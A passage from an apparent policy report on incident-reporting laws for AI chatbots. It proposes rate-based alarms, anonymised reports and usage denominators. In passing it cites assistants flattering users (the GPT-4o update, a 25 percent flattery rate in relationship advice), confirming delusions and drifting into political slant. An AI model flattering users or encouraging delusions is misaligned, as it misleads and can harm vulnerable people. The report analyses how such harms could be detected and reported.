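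A gradual political slant is even harder for these rules to cover. Suppose an assistant's answers on rents, taxes and schools favour one party slightly more each month. Nobody could identify a day when the harm happened or a person who suffered it.

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence how people vote. From December 2027, the provider of a chatbot built to promote a candidate could therefore have to report serious incidents. An assistant that develops a slant by accident has no such purpose, and a company that secretly steers its assistant is unlikely to declare one. Article 73 also sets a two-day reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several countries. Of the reporting triggers, this one comes closest to covering collective harm, but it applies only to high-risk systems,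 and a slanted answer is usually legal.

| Rule | Flattering update | Death after long chats | Gradual slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three state laws | No | No | No |
| Article 73 | No | No, unless the system is high-risk | Only for a system meant to influence votes, and only after serious harm or a breach of law |
| Code of Practice | Only if the provider suspects serious harm to health | Yes, if the provider learns of it | Unlikely |
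| SB 243 | No | At most, adds to a yearly count | No |
| OECD framework | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, as a series of events, voluntarily |

Legislators had a reason to write narrow triggers. If companies had to report every harmful reply, an agency would receive more reports than it could read and might miss the few urgent ones. But most of these triggers depend on an event with a date, a victim and a cause. Gradual influence has small effects on many people over many months, so it can do considerable damage without producing such an event.

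### A trigger based on rates

Where there is no single event to report, a law could list behaviours that providers must measure, such as confirming a delusion or discouraging a user from seeking help. If one became much more common after an update, the provider would have to file a short notice. None of the six rules works this way.

A simple version would set off an alarm when a behaviour doubles. Suppose it normally occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and the provider checks n conversations a week. The expected number of cases is λ = n/1,000. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance of seeing at least k in a week when nothing has changed is

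P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

A provider that tracks 20 behaviours makes 1,040 such checks a year. The table shows how many false alarms it should expect and its chance of catching a real doubling in the first week.

| Conversations checked each week | Expected cases | Alarm at | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 33 | 54% |
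| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 53% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 40 | One in 18 years | 52% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 75 | 0.6 | More than 99% |

Larger samples reduce false alarms, but an alarm set at twice the normal rate misses almost half of real doublings in the first week. In the last row, the alarm goes off at one and a half times the normal rate, and the larger sample keeps false alarms rare. Checking 50,000 conversations would cost about $25 per run at the rate Anthropic's researchers estimated for Clio. If a few heavy users account for most of the cases, the cases are not independent and false alarms become more common, so the provider should count users as well as cases.

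Some alarms will reflect real changes that the assistant didn't cause, such as more people discussing distress after an earthquake or a frightening news story. Comparing users who have the update with users who don't, as in a staged release, removes most of this problem. Classifier error can lead to missed alarms, because false flags can hide a real doubling, so the trigger should use a rate that an auditor has corrected for these errors.

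Doubling is also the wrong test for some behaviours. If a behaviour grows by 5 percent a week, no weekly change will look alarming, but after a year the behaviour will be more than 12 times as common. The provider should therefore also compare each week with a fixed date. The rule needs a minimum number of users, because a very rare behaviour can double without affecting many people, and a ceiling on the rate, because a very common behaviour may never double. A company should not escape scrutiny for something like Claude's 25 percent rate of flattery in relationship advice just because the rate is stable.

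For political slant, the provider has to count each direction separately. Suppose 10 percent of an assistant's election answers are one-sided, with half favouring each of two parties. After an update, 9 percent favour one party and 1 percent favour the other. An alarm based on the overall rate would miss this change because the rate is still 10 percent, so the alarm should be based on the gap between the parties, which has grown from zero to 8 percentage points.

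Such a trigger might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update during the trial with a small group of users. OpenAI looked at whether those users liked the replies, whereas a classifier would have measured the flattery directly. Without published rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether flattery increased enough to set off the trigger.

The notice should be due within 72 hours and state only the behaviour, the model version, the two rates and the sample sizes. The provider could then have two weeks to look for the cause, and the authority would close most cases at that point. Fines should apply to late or false notices rather than to the alarm itself, because fining alarms would give companies a reason to choose insensitive classifiers. A reporting duty that starts only when a company "becomes aware" of harm likewise rewards companies for not looking, so the law has to require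 the measurements too.

### Reports without names

A report on influence rarely needs to identify the user. It can give the product, the version, the dates, the kind of harm, a short description of what the assistant did and the number of accounts affected. As with evidence in an enforcement case, the company can keep the conversation and file only its fingerprint. An official who needs the text can ask for it separately, with the family's consent where possible.

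Removing the name of someone who has died may not hide their identity, because a newspaper may already have reported their age, town and date of death. A public summary should give only a broad region and the quarter of the year, while the confidential report gives the exact dates. SB 243 bars operators from including users' identifying details in their yearly reports.

The state laws protect privacy mostly by keeping incident reports secret. CalMatters (2025) reported that Californians cannot get the reports through public records requests, and that the copies the state shares with legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. The public will get a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a state receives only three reports in a year, officials will struggle to write a summary that is both anonymous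 and informative.

Companies may be more candid if their reports are confidential, but Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A better compromise for incidents of harmful influence would be to publish the behaviour, the system's version and the rates promptly, since none of these identifies a user.

### The missing denominator

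An official who knows only the number of reports can't tell whether a service is dangerous. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have discussed their distress with it. A report therefore has to describe what the assistant did, and officials need usage figures to judge how common that behavior is.

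Stein and colleagues propose linking three kinds of information: how businesses build AI into their products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. They suggest that governments request figures such as the number of users, the volume of use by sector and region, and what people use a system for, such as therapy. They acknowledge that such figures may expose users' data or reveal market opportunities to competitors. The paper doesn't test whether linking this information would improve regulators' decisions.

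The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose a general assistant has 800 million weekly users and 40 reports of serious harm, while a companion app has 20 million users and 10 reports.

| Service | Reports | Per million weekly users | Users who confide in it | Per million of those users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 40 | 0.05 | 16 million | 2.5 |
| Companion app | 10 | 0.5 | 12 million | 0.8 |

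The companion app has ten times as many reports per user as the general assistant, but the general assistant has three times as many per user who confides in the service. The second comparison is fairer for emotional harm, but only if both companies search equally hard for cases. If the companion app has no channel for complaints, its ten reports may be a small fraction of the actual cases.

The simplest way to link a report to the usage figures is through the fingerprint of the model version and system prompt. If a family reports that an assistant encouraged a delusion on 26 April, the provider can look up the version that replied and count how often it did the same thing with other users. The provider can do this inside its own systems and send the authority only the totals. Twelve cases in a million conversations, unchanged since the previous version, would suggest a rare and persistent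 fault, while a rise from 12 to 400 would suggest that the update caused the problem.

The provider can do this only if it still has the data. The EU's 2026 amendments let the AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain "all data and documents" the Office needs to check compliance with the AI Act. This wording is broader than the DSA's, which mentions only documents, and seems to cover conversations. The Office could issue such an order as soon as a report arrived, before the provider's routine deletion removed the chats from the weeks in question.
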